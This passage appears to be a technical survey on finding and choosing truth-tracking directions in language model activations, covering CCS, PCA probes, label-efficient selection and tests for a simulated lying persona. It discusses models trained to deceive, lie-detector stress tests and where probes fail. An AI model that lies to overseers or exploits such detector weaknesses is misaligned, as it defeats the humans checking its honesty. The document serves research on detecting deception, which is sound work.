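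This check can't show which of the three splits is the by-product, because each is the combination of the other two. Dropping the least prominent split works in the four-group example, but would remove truth if truth were the least prominent. Taking Alice's opinion out of the prompt is better. In the example, the contrast differences then become $(0,\,t,\,0)$, so the truth probe still separates the questions but the probe for whether Alice is right no longer does.

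Cluster normalisation doesn't remove this by-product. Among the questions where Alice says "Yes", the third coordinate is 0.5 if the true answer is "Yes" and −0.5 if it is "No". These values average to zero, so subtracting the average doesn't change them. Laurito and colleagues confirm in their derivation that the method doesn't remove features combining a distraction with truth.

### Evidence that models represent combinations

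Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, tried to refute the idea that language models represent exclusive-ors of unrelated features, but his results supported it. He gave the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 true and false statements about cities, along with their negations, and put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. The model has no obvious use for the exclusive-or of "Alice" and "not", but a linear probe trained on labels classified it with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy, as it did for every other combination he tried.

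The baseline for this test is 75%, because a probe that can read only "Alice" and "not" separately can get three of the four groups right. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, probes could still detect "Alice" and "not" but did no better than 75% on the exclusive-or. The exclusive-or therefore seems to depend on something the model learned.

Readers raised several doubts under the post. Some accuracies on the shuffled model were well below 50%, which should not happen with independent test data. Marks traced this to his small data set, where having too many true statements about India in the training data leaves too few in the test data. This lowers accuracy, so it can't explain the near-perfect scores, but he also reran the experiment on 10,000 inputs to check. Another reader tested a different model, combining "Alice" with the sentiment of Amazon reviews. Probes were more than 90% accurate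 on each feature but at most 75% accurate on the exclusive-or, no better than the baseline. A third reader passed invented data through random networks and found exclusive-ors only when the features were highly redundant.

Even if such combinations are common, they are probably weak. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for truth only on questions where Alice says "Yes". The truth coordinate and the third coordinate always have the same sign on these questions, so the probe uses both. When Alice says "No", the two have opposite signs. If they were equally strong, they would cancel and accuracy would fall to 50%. Real probes often transfer better than this. For example, a probe that Marks trained on "Alice:" statements worked on "Bob:" statements. In his plots, "not" appeared in the first principal component and "Alice" in the third, but their exclusive-or became visible only from the sixth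 onwards.

*Compressed Computation* (2025) reports a similar difference in a toy network. A linear probe could read the exclusive-or of two inputs, but it needed a weight vector about 2.4 times as long as the one for a single input. A limit on the vector's length would therefore favour the single input.

A model may store these combinations partly because they let a linear step compute any yes/no function of two features, provided the features and their exclusive-or lie along separate directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a related result, in which neurons that respond to nonlinear mixtures of variables make linear classification easier. Rohin Shah, one of the researchers behind the "Banana" and "Shed" experiments, expects combinations of three or more features to be much rarer, whether they arise by accident or because they are useful. If only pairs matter,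 twenty features have 190 combinations instead of more than a million. Activations with 4,096 dimensions also cannot contain a million directions at right angles to one another.

Marks used labels and ordinary activations, so his results don't show how many combinations an unsupervised search on contrast differences would return.

### Comparing with null results

A search can return consistent, well-separated splits even from data that lacks the structure of interest. Researchers can measure how often this happens by removing that structure from the data and running the search on the result.

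Random probes are the simplest comparison. The early replication of CCS that measured them at about 75% accuracy on some easy data sets recommended using them as the baseline instead of 50%. Burns replied that an improvement from 75% to 95% still removes four-fifths of the errors, and he doubted that random probes do so well on most models and data sets. The four-group example shows how random probes can beat 50%. In its first two coordinates, about one random direction in five splits the questions by truth and the rest split them by Alice's answer, so the average accuracy is about 60% without any training.

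The accuracy comparison needs labels, but a researcher can make the same comparison without labels by using a split's consistency, gap or stability. The null has to include the same selection as the search, because the best of many random directions scores higher than a typical one. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) looked for directions that distinguish two groups of models. The directions it found had a separation score of 1.10 on held-out images, compared with 0.43 for random directions ranked by the same criterion and 0.03 for directions found after shuffling the group labels. Comparing only with the shuffled labels would have made the result look much stronger.

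For belief probes, a researcher can shuffle the contrast pairs by matching each "Yes" activation with the "No" activation of a different question. This keeps the activations but breaks the consistency within pairs. In the four-group example, the consistency ratio along Alice's direction rises from 0 to 1, and the variance of the contrast difference falls from 9 to 4.5. If the search finds equally consistent splits in the shuffled pairs, as it easily could with more dimensions than questions, then consistency in the real pairs is not evidence of anything. To test for gaps, the researcher can replace the contrast differences with random points from a bell curve with the same covariance, which have the same prominent directions but no clusters.

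Shuffling the network's weights, as Marks did, shows which splits come from the wording alone. Probes on his shuffled model could detect individual words but could not distinguish true statements from false ones, so a split that reappears in a shuffled network is unlikely to track truth.

A program can also label many surface features, such as the length of a text or which option comes first, and compare these labels with every split on the list. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) includes such a control for a model trained to deceive. It uses a randomised code to make the output token unrelated to truth, then fits one probe to the token and another to truth. At the final layer, the token probe scored 0.975 and the truth probe scored 1.000. Both features were easy to read from the activations, so a high score for one did not rule out the other.

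### Changing the prompt and the final token

A split may depend on how the researcher words the prompt. To check this, the researcher can put the same questions into several prompts and match the splits across prompts by their answers. When Farquhar and colleagues added an instruction to avoid popular myths, they tried it with and without addressing the model as Professor Smith, in case naming a character mattered. Both versions improved accuracy on Chinchilla, so the instruction was enough there without the character. The differences were less systematic on the two T5 models, and T5-11B was mostly at chance.

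A prompt's wording affects how easy truth is to find, so deleting every split that is missing under some prompts could delete the one that tracks truth. It is safer to keep all the splits and record which prompts each one appeared under.

Matching splits by direction would not work as a way to find duplicates. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* compares probes trained on labelled statements alone with probes trained on labelled statements that follow a question such as "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two directions were almost at right angles, although both kinds of probe could separate true statements from false ones. The prompts ended in different punctuation marks, but replacing the colon with a full stop gave consistent results in the layers where truth directions emerge.

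The final token can matter much more in other cases. The replication of CCS added text after the answer, so that the last token was no longer the answer. UnifiedQA was unaffected. On GPT-J's last layer, adding a full stop made no difference, but adding "That's right!" or "Mark for this question:" made CCS much less accurate. A probe trained with labels still did well, so the information was present. CCS also did better eight layers earlier. A speculative explanation in the replication is that the last layer mostly keeps what the model needs to predict the next token, which may not include whether an earlier answer was true.

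*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) moved a truth probe from the last token of a statement to the marker that ends the speaker's turn. The probe's score rose from 0.628 to 0.900 on a data set of models playing characters with false beliefs, but fell from 0.982 to 0.923 on a test of whether likelihood confounds the probe. No single token was best for both tests, so a list made from activations at only one token may miss a split that is easy to find at another.

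### Changing the layer and negating the statement

Early layers can contain a split that looks like truth until the researcher tests it on negated statements. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones. In layers 4 to 10 of a 32-layer Llama model, the probes misclassified almost every negated statement. Probes from later layers classified both kinds correctly.

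The researchers measured how much of the truth-related variance lay along each of two directions. One tracks truth whether or not a statement contains "not", and the other reverses for negated statements. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about a third, and in the middle layers the general direction accounted for the larger share. For arithmetic and for counting cities in a list, truth became readable only in even later layers. A researcher should therefore search several layers and test every split on negated statements. The right layers also differ between models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that whether a truth probe works on negated statements depends more on the model than on the type of probe.

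Appearing in many layers doesn't make a split more likely to track truth. When Farquhar and colleagues repeated their explicit-opinion experiment at different layers of Chinchilla, the probes predicted Alice's opinion at all of them.

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, turned the negation test into two scores for CCS. They wrote pairs of opposed statements, one harmful and one safe, and added "Yes" and "No" to each. The probe then gives four probabilities, $p(x^+)$ and $p(x^-)$ for one statement and $p(\bar x^+)$ and $p(\bar x^-)$ for its opposite. Their contradiction index is

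$$\text{CI}=p(x^+)\,p(\bar x^+)+p(x^-)\,p(\bar x^-)$$

The index is high when the probe accepts both a statement and its negation, or rejects both. Suppose a probe gives "Cats are mammals" 0.92 with "Yes" and 0.08 with "No", and gives "Cats are not mammals" 0.11 with "Yes" and 0.89 with "No". Its index is 0.17. A probe that ignored the word "not" would give both statements 0.92 with "Yes" and 0.08 with "No", for an index of 0.85.

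The other score, polar consistency, compares accepting a statement with rejecting its opposite:

$$\text{PC}=\tfrac12\left[\bigl(p(x^+)-p(\bar x^-)\bigr)^2+\bigl(p(x^-)-p(\bar x^+)\bigr)^2\right]s$$

Here $s$ is +1 if the probe gives the higher value to the same statement after "Yes" and after "No", and −1 if the order reverses. The consistent cat probe scores 0.001. But a probe that always returns 0.5 scores zero and has a contradiction index of 0.5, so a score near zero means little unless the index is also low.

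As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". Across 16 models, this worsened the scores of only those that had separated harmful from safe statements well. The control helps check a list because a split that reverses as readily after "ttt" as after "not" is only detecting an extra word. Neither test removes splits that track a simulated person's beliefs. If Alice thinks cats are mammals, she also rejects "cats are not mammals", so a probe for her opinion passes both tests.

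### Planting features to find the detection limit

None of the checks so far can find a split that is missing from the list. To test for gaps, a researcher can plant a feature with known labels, run the whole search, and see whether any split on the list matches those labels. Repeating this with weaker and weaker features shows how weak a feature can get before the search misses it.

A researcher can adjust the strength in text by repeating an opinion. Farquhar and colleagues repeated Alice's opinion between zero and seven times and measured how well the probes predicted it. Adding a small vector to the contrast differences of half the questions and subtracting it from the rest gives exact control over the strength, but a vector added by hand may be easier or harder to find than a feature the model computed itself.

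The next table shows the results expected from a PCA search with 1,000 questions, 4,096 dimensions and noise of 0.5 in every coordinate. These results come from standard large-sample formulas, and the accuracies are for new questions.

| Variance of planted feature | Accuracy along its true direction | Accuracy of the component PCA finds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 98% | 89% |
| 0.7 | 95% | 77% |
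| 0.55 | 93% | 63% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 50% |

PCA cannot recover the feature at all when its variance falls below the noise variance times the square root of the ratio of dimensions to questions, here $0.25\times\sqrt{4.096}=0.51$. A feature just above this limit is still easy to read for anyone who knows its direction. With 10,000 questions, the limit would fall to 0.16. In real activations the noise differs between directions, so a researcher has to measure the limit by planting features. No published study seems to have done this for a list of splits.

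### Estimating how many splits are missing

Two independent searches give a rough estimate of how many splits both have missed. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose one search finds 12 splits, another finds 10, and 8 appear in both. The second search found 8 of the first search's 12, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all the splits there are, the total is

$$\frac{12\times10}{8}=15$$

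Together, the two searches found 14 different splits, and the overlap between their results suggests that only one is missing. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping.

The estimate assumes that every split is equally easy to find. Suppose instead that 8 splits are so prominent that every search finds them, and 30 others are faint. The first search finds 4 of the faint splits and the second finds 2. About three times in four, the two searches will have no faint splits in common. In that case, the counts are again 12, 10 and 8, and the formula again gives 15, but the real total is 38. Using two searches of the same type makes the underestimate worse, because they tend to miss the same splits.

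Planted features can correct for this. If each search finds planted features of similar strength 10% of the time, at least one of the two searches finds them 19% of the time. With 6 faint splits on the list, the estimate is then about $6/0.19\approx32$ faint splits in all, and about 40 splits of any strength. The estimate is rough because it is based on only six splits, and it leaves out any features that neither search could detect.

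## Choosing a split with a small number of trusted labels

The simplest way to choose from the list is to find the correct answers to a few questions and keep the candidate split that matches those answers. This can take far fewer labels than training a probe, but only if the list includes a split that closely tracks truth.

### How many bits the choice takes

Each split has two possible polarities, so a list of $K$ splits offers $2K$ sets of answers. Choosing one takes $\log_2(2K)$ bits, or about 5.3 bits for 20 splits. One of these bits picks the polarity, and published accuracies usually already include that choice. Burns and colleagues used the test labels to make it. Canavan and colleagues did the same for all their fully unsupervised methods, using whichever polarity gave the higher AUROC.

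In the four-group example, the activations can be split by Alice's answer, by truth, or by whether Alice is right. Either side of each split could be the "true" side, so there are six candidate sets of answers. A correct label on any question rules out three of them, because each split has one candidate that matches the label and one that doesn't. The researcher then labels a question on which the remaining three disagree, which leaves one or two. Two or three labels are therefore enough to find the correct set.

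The early CCS replication gives a count of at least 20 bits instead, because combinations of its 20 orthogonal probes were often good probes too. If the weights in a combination can take any value, Cover's formula gives about $2^{133}$ possible labellings of 1,000 questions. The right count depends on how the model stores truth in the 20 directions.

| What the 20 directions contain | What the labels have to settle | Bits |
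|---|---|---|
| Noisy copies of truth | The polarity | 1 |
| Truth in one direction, other features in the rest | Which direction, and its polarity | 5.3 |
| Parts of truth in many directions, mixed with other features | The weight of each direction | 20 or more |

The replication's own results fit the top row best, but without a comparison of the probes' answers, the bottom row remains possible.

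### How many random labels that means

A label provides at most one bit, and less if most candidates give the same answer to the question. Suppose that truth is on the list, that the labels are correct, and that the researcher picks questions at random. A wrong candidate that differs from truth on a share $\varepsilon$ of questions survives $m$ labels with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. With $K$ wrong candidates, the chance that any of them survives is at most $K(1-\varepsilon)^m$. To keep this below $\delta$, the researcher needs

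$$m\ge\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{-\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

The table gives the number of labels that removes every wrong candidate with 99% certainty.

| Wrong candidates | Each differs from truth on half the questions | On a tenth | On a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 (20 splits with both polarities) | 12 | 79 | 823 |
| 1,000 | 17 | 110 | 1,146 |
| 1,048,576 (all combinations of 20 probes) | 27 | 176 | 1,838 |

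Going from 39 wrong candidates to a million only about doubles the number of labels needed, while halving the distance between the candidates and truth can have the same effect. A researcher can therefore keep a long list, since each doubtful candidate adds only a fraction of a label and deleting the one that tracks truth would make the right choice impossible.

A candidate that differs from truth on only 1% of questions takes many labels to rule out, but choosing it by mistake usually does little harm. It does more harm if its few errors fall on the questions that matter most. The opinion of a well-informed person could be such a candidate, because it differs from truth mainly on hard questions.

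### Disputed questions and wrong labels

Labeling randomly chosen questions is wasteful when two candidate splits give the same answer to most of them. If the candidates differ on a tenth of the questions, about nine in ten labels won't help the researcher choose between them. The researcher can find the disagreements without knowing the correct answers, and can label only those questions. If the labels are correct and one of the two candidates matches the truth on every question, one label on a disputed question is enough to identify it.

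Suppose instead that each label has a 10% chance of being wrong. The researcher labels five disputed questions and keeps the candidate that matches at least three of the labels. This goes wrong only if three or more labels are wrong, which has probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom5k\,0.1^k\,0.9^{5-k}=0.0086$$

so the error is under 1%. Collecting five disputed questions at random would take about 50 labels. With 20 candidates, the researcher can compare them in pairs, as in a knock-out tournament. Truth then faces at most five rivals, and the chance that it loses to any of them is at most 4.3%. Using nine labels per comparison brings this below 0.5%.

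The researcher can save more labels by stopping as soon as one candidate is three labels ahead. When labels are 90% reliable, each one multiplies the odds in favour of the candidate it matches by nine, so a lead of three gives odds of 729 to 1. Reaching that lead takes 3.7 labels on average. Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues (2024) use a similar update in *All models are wrong, some are useful* to choose among pretrained classifiers. In tests on more than 1,500 classifiers, their method found the best one with up to 94% fewer labels than the strongest alternative.

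These calculations assume that labelling errors are random, but people's mistakes often aren't. Suppose one candidate tracks what the labeller would say. It differs from truth only on questions the labeller gets wrong, so every label on those questions supports the wrong candidate, and collecting more of them makes the researcher more confident in it. This happens even if the labeller is right on 99% of all questions. A trusted label therefore has to come from a check that doesn't depend on the labeller's opinion, such as a calculation or a measurement.

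### Training classifiers to disagree, then labelling where they do

DivDis, the method in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, both lists the competing splits and chooses one. Lee and colleagues designed it for training data in which two features predict the label equally well. Their example is a set of photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier can label them all correctly using either the animal or the background, and one labelled photograph of a cow in the desert would be enough to show which it should use.

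DivDis trains one neural network with several output layers, called heads, each of which is a separate classifier. It needs labelled training examples and a set of unlabelled examples in which the features come apart. Training minimises

$$\sum_i\mathcal L(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\ne j}I(\hat y_i;\hat y_j)+\lambda_2\sum_iD_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(\hat y_i)\,\Vert\,p(y)\bigr)$$

The first sum is the ordinary error of each head $f_i$ on the labelled examples. The second is the mutual information between the heads' answers $\hat y_i$ and $\hat y_j$ on the unlabelled examples. Minimizing it pushes the heads towards different features. The last is optional and keeps each head's share of "yes" answers close to an expected share $p(y)$, so that no head can make the second term small by always giving the same answer.

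To choose a head, the researcher adds up the differences between the heads' outputs on each unlabelled example, labels the examples with the largest totals, and keeps the head that gets the most of them right.

One test used Waterbirds, a set of images made by pasting photographs of water birds and land birds onto backgrounds of water or land. Lee and colleagues removed every training image in which the bird and background didn't match, so the background predicted the label perfectly. They measured accuracy on each of the four combinations of bird and background and reported the lowest. Every method in the table trained two classifiers.

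| Method | Accuracy on the worst combination |
|---|---|
| DivDis | 82.4% |
| Two independently trained networks, choosing one with labels | 36.0% |
| Two independently trained networks, averaged | 34.8% |
| An earlier method for training diverse classifiers | 33.4% |

Random guessing would give 50%, so the other methods were following the background. Using labels to choose between the independent networks improved the result by only about one point, presumably because both had learned the same feature.

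DivDis normally used 16 labels for this choice, but with 4 it beat two methods that used 128 labels for further training. On images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, one label was enough to pick the better head if it was for an example the heads disagreed on, while labelling randomly chosen examples took about 32 labels.

Lee and colleagues trained these image classifiers on labelled images. They also tested DivDis on text in which words such as "never" predicted that one sentence contradicted another. Its accuracy on the worst group was 71.5%, compared with 40.5% for the best alternative. But they trained a whole network in that test too, and no published study seems to have used DivDis on a language model's activations. A version for belief probes could take its labelled examples from easy questions, where a person's opinion matches the truth, and its unlabelled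 examples from hard ones.

Lee and colleagues also give a bound on the number of random labels that identifies the best of $N$ heads with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$m=\frac{2\,(\ln 2N-\ln\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the runner-up. For 20 heads and 99% certainty, the bound gives 67 labels if $\Delta$ is 50 percentage points and 1,659 if it is 10. These numbers are larger than those in the earlier table because the bound allows every head to make mistakes, which is more realistic for probes.

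Here too, labelling the questions on which probes disagree reduces the number of labels needed. If two probes have accuracies of 90% and 80% and unrelated errors, they disagree on 26% of questions, and the better probe is right on 69% of those. Labelling about 30 disputed questions is enough to identify the better probe with 99% certainty, compared with about 120 questions chosen at random.

### When no candidate on the list is good

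*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tested DivDis and a related method, D-BAT, assuming the best head was always chosen, so any failure came from the list of heads. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the unlabelled data didn't suit the method. DivDis does best when the misleading feature is right on half of the unlabelled examples, as Alice is in the original four-group example. D-BAT, which rewards disagreement instead of independence, does best when the misleading feature is always wrong.

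The network's earlier training also mattered, and using the second-best choice lowered the score by up to 20 points. On the modified Waterbirds data, DivDis with a less suitable network reached only 49% with two heads. Adding more heads didn't help, as three, four and five gave 52%, 50% and 48%.

They also prove that variety alone doesn't guarantee that a list includes truth. For 1,000 questions, a list can contain 1,999 sets of answers, none more than 50% accurate and no two agreeing on more than half the questions. One of these sets is truth with its polarity reversed, which a label would reveal. But even without that set, the list can contain 999 different splits that are all unrelated to truth. So a researcher who penalises agreement can get a long, varied list that leaves truth out.

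Trusted labels can at least show when none of the candidate splits is close to truth. This is the case if every candidate matches about half of the labels for 30 randomly chosen statements, whichever side of the split the researcher calls true.

### Using the candidates' consensus

Starting from a guess about which candidate is best can also reduce the number of labels needed. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called CODA, which treats the candidates' combined prediction as a provisional label and uses it to estimate how often each candidate makes each kind of mistake. CODA then repeatedly picks the example whose label should most reduce uncertainty about which candidate is best, and updates its estimates with that label.

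In tests on 26 tasks with pretrained image and text classifiers, CODA usually needed few labels to find a classifier within one percentage point of the best. It needed fewer than 25 in more than half the tasks and fewer than 100 in more than 80%. Removing the consensus made early choices considerably worse.

For a list of belief probes, the consensus could mislead. The classifiers in these tests had all learned to do the task, so their shared answers were mostly right, but unsupervised probes have no such training. In the four-group example, most random CCS starts lead to Alice's opinion, so the consensus of 20 probes would be her answers, and the labels would have to outweigh it. Merging duplicates first and giving each remaining split the same initial odds keeps Alice's opinion from getting this head start.

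CODA also has trouble when one answer is much more common than the other and some candidates favour the common answer. On one such task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, it settled on a classifier that always gave the same answer. By the researchers' measure, CODA did six times worse there than random labelling. Belief probes would face the same problem on data in which nearly all the claims are true.

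### Training a probe on the same labels

A researcher with a few labels could train a probe on those labels instead of listing the splits. In the four-group example, suppose the noise is 0.5 in each of 4,096 dimensions. A simple probe subtracts the average contrast difference of the questions labelled "no" from the average for those labelled "yes". With 32 labels, this probe is right on about 62% of new questions, because the noise in thousands of dimensions outweighs the truth coordinate.

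PCA on 1,000 unlabelled questions finds a component that separates true from false with 89% accuracy. If the researcher lists 20 components and the rest are unrelated to truth, labelling 32 randomly chosen questions is enough to pick the right one more than 99% of the time. The simple probe would need about 800 labels to reach 89% accuracy, because it has to learn the direction from the labels, whereas PCA finds it from the unlabelled questions. If PCA had missed truth, though, training the probe on 800 labels would be the better option.

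Training a probe directly can work with fewer labels in some cases. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers. They used one to ten positive examples, with 1,750 negative examples for spam and 340 for dishonesty. Using the extra negatives instead of equal numbers of both raised the AUROC of the best probes by about 0.05 on average. Larger models often needed fewer positive examples.

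Their method suits rare properties, because most ordinary examples can then serve as negatives. This doesn't work for hard questions with evenly balanced answers. It is also possible to combine choosing from a list with training a probe directly, using the same labels to check whether the new probe beats every candidate.

### Labels from easier tasks

When labels on the hard questions are too expensive, a researcher can use labels from easier questions, such as comparisons of numbers. Evidence is mixed on how well a probe trained on easy questions works on hard ones.

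*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) tested such probes on models that answer truthfully when one name appears in the prompt and untruthfully on hard problems when another appears. Probes trained only on easy, truthful examples still recovered much of the truth on hard problems where the model's output was wrong. Training only on easy examples reduced their accuracy only slightly.

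In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probes trained on simple facts worked on other tasks that required recalling facts, but did much worse when the model had to count items. Probes trained on arithmetic with one operation failed on expressions with several. A probe trained on one of the counting tasks could separate true from false statements on that task, so the information was present but lay along a different direction.

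Such cases are a reason to search for candidates on the hard questions and use the easy labels only to choose among them. But if truth lies along different directions in the two tasks, the right candidate for the hard questions may do no better than chance on the easy ones, and the easy labels would then fail to identify it.

An easy task can also have a misleading feature. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published truth probes with classifiers that see only the wording of the statements. Probes trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were 97% accurate on statements about Spanish translations, while the wording-only classifiers were 49% accurate. But probes trained only on "larger than" statements were 7% accurate on "smaller than" statements in a 13-billion-parameter model and 55% accurate in a 70-billion-parameter one.

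At 7% accuracy, the smaller model's probe reversed nearly every answer. It had probably learned whether the first number was larger, which matches truth in "larger than" statements and is the opposite of truth in "smaller than" statements. A candidate that tracked this feature would score 100% on "larger than" statements alone but 50% on an equal mix of both kinds. The easy set should therefore include statements for which the obvious alternatives to truth give the wrong answer.

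### Ensembles of 128 or 256 probes

Canavan and colleagues hoped that unsupervised methods could find the prominent concepts in the hard data and that easy labels could exclude the wrong ones. They built ensembles of 128 or 256 members, either random probes or the leading principal components. Each ensemble's answer is a weighted sum of its members' scores.

One type of ensemble weights its members by consensus, with the polarity matching described earlier, so it needs labels only for the final polarity. The other type uses labelled "larger than" statements. It measures each member's AUROC on them, $A_i$, and sets the weights to

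$$w_i=\frac{e^{(A_i-0.5)/0.1}}{\sum_je^{(A_j-0.5)/0.1}}$$

This weighting favours accurate members without selecting a single one. A member with an AUROC of 0.9 gets 55 times the weight of a member at chance, but only 30% of the total weight if the other 127 members are all at chance. A member with an AUROC of 0.1 would separate true from false statements as well as one with an AUROC of 0.9 if its polarity were reversed, but the formula gives it almost no weight.

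The clearest gain was on LIAR, where only the ensembles of principal components tracked factual correctness instead of political leaning when the prompt specified correctness. This may be because political leaning dominated the first component and the other components diluted it.

The same ensembles still followed toxicity on the online comments. Only a prompting method that repeatedly relabels its own examples avoided this. The ensembles also did poorly on a test of spotting malicious computer commands when nearly all the training examples were safe. On that test, a plain probe trained on number comparisons reached an AUROC of 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, and no other method exceeded 0.75. So adding information from the hard data to the easy labels can make a probe worse.

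Canavan and colleagues therefore say that their combined methods "only partially mitigate" the loss of accuracy. In a post about the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), they write that the improvement comes "occasionally (but not reliably)". Without labels on the hard task, a developer couldn't tell whether the task resembled LIAR or the online comments.

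### Averaging the candidates or selecting one

Averaging works well when the candidates are noisy copies of the same feature. In the earlier example with 20 noisy truth coordinates, selecting one would discard the information in the other 19.

A weighted ensemble works badly when the candidates track different features. Suppose the list for the four-group example includes a component for Alice's opinion, with scores of $3a$, and one for truth, with scores of $t$, and the researcher weights them with the formula above. If Alice is right on half of the easy questions, the truth component gets nearly 150 times the weight of Alice's component, and the ensemble follows truth. But if she is right on 90% of them, the truth component gets only 2.7 times the weight. Because the scores for her opinion are three times as large, the ensemble then gives her answer to every question, including those she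 gets wrong. Selecting the component with the highest AUROC would still pick the truth component.

Rescaling the scores to equal variance would also fix this example. But when Canavan and colleagues rescaled the members of their ensembles, performance on the maths problems with a professor's opinion got worse, perhaps because rescaling also amplifies components that are mostly noise.

If Alice is right on all of the easy questions, her opinion and truth get the same score, and neither approach can work.

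A researcher can combine the two approaches by averaging the candidates within each group of duplicates, then using labels to choose a group. There seems to be no published test of this on belief probes.

Selecting one direction may not be enough if truth is spread over many. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) trained small nonlinear probes on a Gemma model's activations for one set of trivia questions and tested them on another set about obscure facts. The probes still worked on the obscure facts with 256 of the 2,304 dimensions. Accuracy dropped sharply below that, and with 16 dimensions or fewer the probes no longer transferred. For a model like this, a list of 20 directions could omit most of what a probe needs. The researcher would then have to use labels to learn weights for many directions, which takes far more than five bits.

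## Choosing a split when no human knows the answers

Human labels can't separate two candidate splits that agree on every question people can answer. One split may track what a well-informed person would say, and the other what the model represents as true. They differ only on questions beyond human knowledge, which nobody has labels for. A few of these questions, such as forecasts, can be labeled later, once the outcomes are known.

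Suppose Alice is now an expert who correctly answers all 900 questions that people can check and half of the 100 that they can't. The contrast differences are $(3a,\,t)$, with noise of 0.5 in every coordinate. Her opinion matches the truth on 950 of the 1,000 questions, and the 50 where they differ all lack labels.

The problem affects the listing step too. On the checkable questions, $a$ always equals $t$, so both features give the same split and no search can tell them apart. Over all 1,000 questions, the second principal component has a variance of only 0.17 excluding noise, below the 0.51 that PCA needs to detect a feature in 4,096 dimensions. The two features are uncorrelated on the hard questions, but there are only 100 of these, and by the same formula PCA needs more than 256 to detect truth.

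### What counts as the model's own belief

Burns guesses that current language models represent roughly what a human would say and have no separate feature for the model's own beliefs. He expects that feature to appear in models with more knowledge than people have. If he is right, researchers can't use current models directly to check whether a selection test works, and have to artificially create a gap between what a human would say and the model's beliefs.

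Farquhar and colleagues cite the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann in the debate over whether language models believe anything, but they don't try to settle it. For their purposes, something in the weights produces consistently successful predictions, and they want to read it. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, use a working definition, under which a model believes a statement if any of these conditions holds:

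- The text in front of the model contains clear evidence for the statement.
- The model asserts the statement once researchers remove a pressure to deny it from the prompt.
- The model does well on training data that it could only do well on by learning the statement.

These conditions are hard to apply to a question beyond human knowledge. The text contains no clear evidence, and nobody can check what the model learned from its training data. If training rewards answers that sound right to people, editing the prompt does not remove the pressure to give such answers.

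### Checking whether a candidate is undecided

Burns proposed a test for distinguishing a feature that represents human opinion from one that represents the model's own view. On a question that no human can answer, the feature for human opinion should score about halfway between true and false, while the feature for the model's view should still score clearly as one or the other. A researcher can apply the test by comparing how widely each candidate's scores spread on easy and hard questions.

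In the example, the scores along Alice's axis have a variance of 9.25 on the checkable questions, including noise. If she has no opinion on the hard questions, the variance falls to 0.25 on those, while the variance along the truth axis stays at 1.25. The difference would be easy to see, but a search confined to the hard questions would not have listed her opinion, because it doesn't vary across them.

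The test fails when people hold firm opinions on hard questions, which is when a researcher needs it most. People are often confident about things they don't know, and representing that confidence would help a model predict their writing. If the model does represent it, the variance along Alice's axis would stay at 9.25. The test also fails if the model doesn't know the answer either, since neither feature would clearly favor true or false. CCS's confidence term rewards clear verdicts on every training question, so the researcher should measure the spread on hard questions that the probe wasn't trained on.

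The closest evidence comes from Canavan and colleagues, who mixed solutions to maths problems with political value judgements, which have no correct answer. They measured how much of the variance in the combined scores came from the maths. A method that was confident about maths and undecided about politics would get close to 100%. On Llama 3.1 70B, some methods ranked the maths solutions with an AUROC above 0.8, but for every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method, less than 60% of the variance came from the maths, which means these methods were about as confident about politics as about maths.

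This shows that a probe won't necessarily give an uncertain result just because a statement has no correct answer. It doesn't refute Burns's test, since people have firm political opinions.

### Catching a persona that lies

A model might also represent what a misaligned AI system would say. This candidate wouldn't be undecided on hard questions, because the imagined system knows the answers and lies about some of them. Burns sketched a test for two candidates, one honest and one lying, when the researcher doesn't know which is which:

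1. Mark the questions on which the candidates disagree. The liar lies on exactly these.
2. Have the model simulate each speaker, and record its activations.
3. Train a probe on each set of activations to predict the disagreements.
4. Treat the speaker whose activations predict them better as the liar.

Burns reasons that deliberate lying requires keeping track of when to lie. He assumes that the simulated liar doesn't know about the test, and that researchers can make the simulation "aware" of its lies, meaning that its activations contain features correlated with them.

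An honest speaker might keep track of the same thing, since someone who knows a subject can often predict what a liar would say about it. The test could even give the wrong answer if the other candidate is mistaken instead of lying. Experts often know which questions the public gets wrong, while the public doesn't, so the disagreements would be easier to predict from the expert's activations and the test would identify the expert as the liar. The test therefore can't separate human opinion from truth, and a researcher would need some other reason to think that one candidate involves deliberate lying. No published trial of this comparison seems to exist.

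### Preferring the simplest feature

An early reader of Burns's proposal thought that other truth-like features would cause little trouble if the model stores truth simply enough. A linear probe for truth is much simpler than a procedure for working out which answers would look true to a human judge, so any method biased toward simple rules should then find truth, with or without labels. On this view, how simply the model stores truth matters more than whether the method is supervised.

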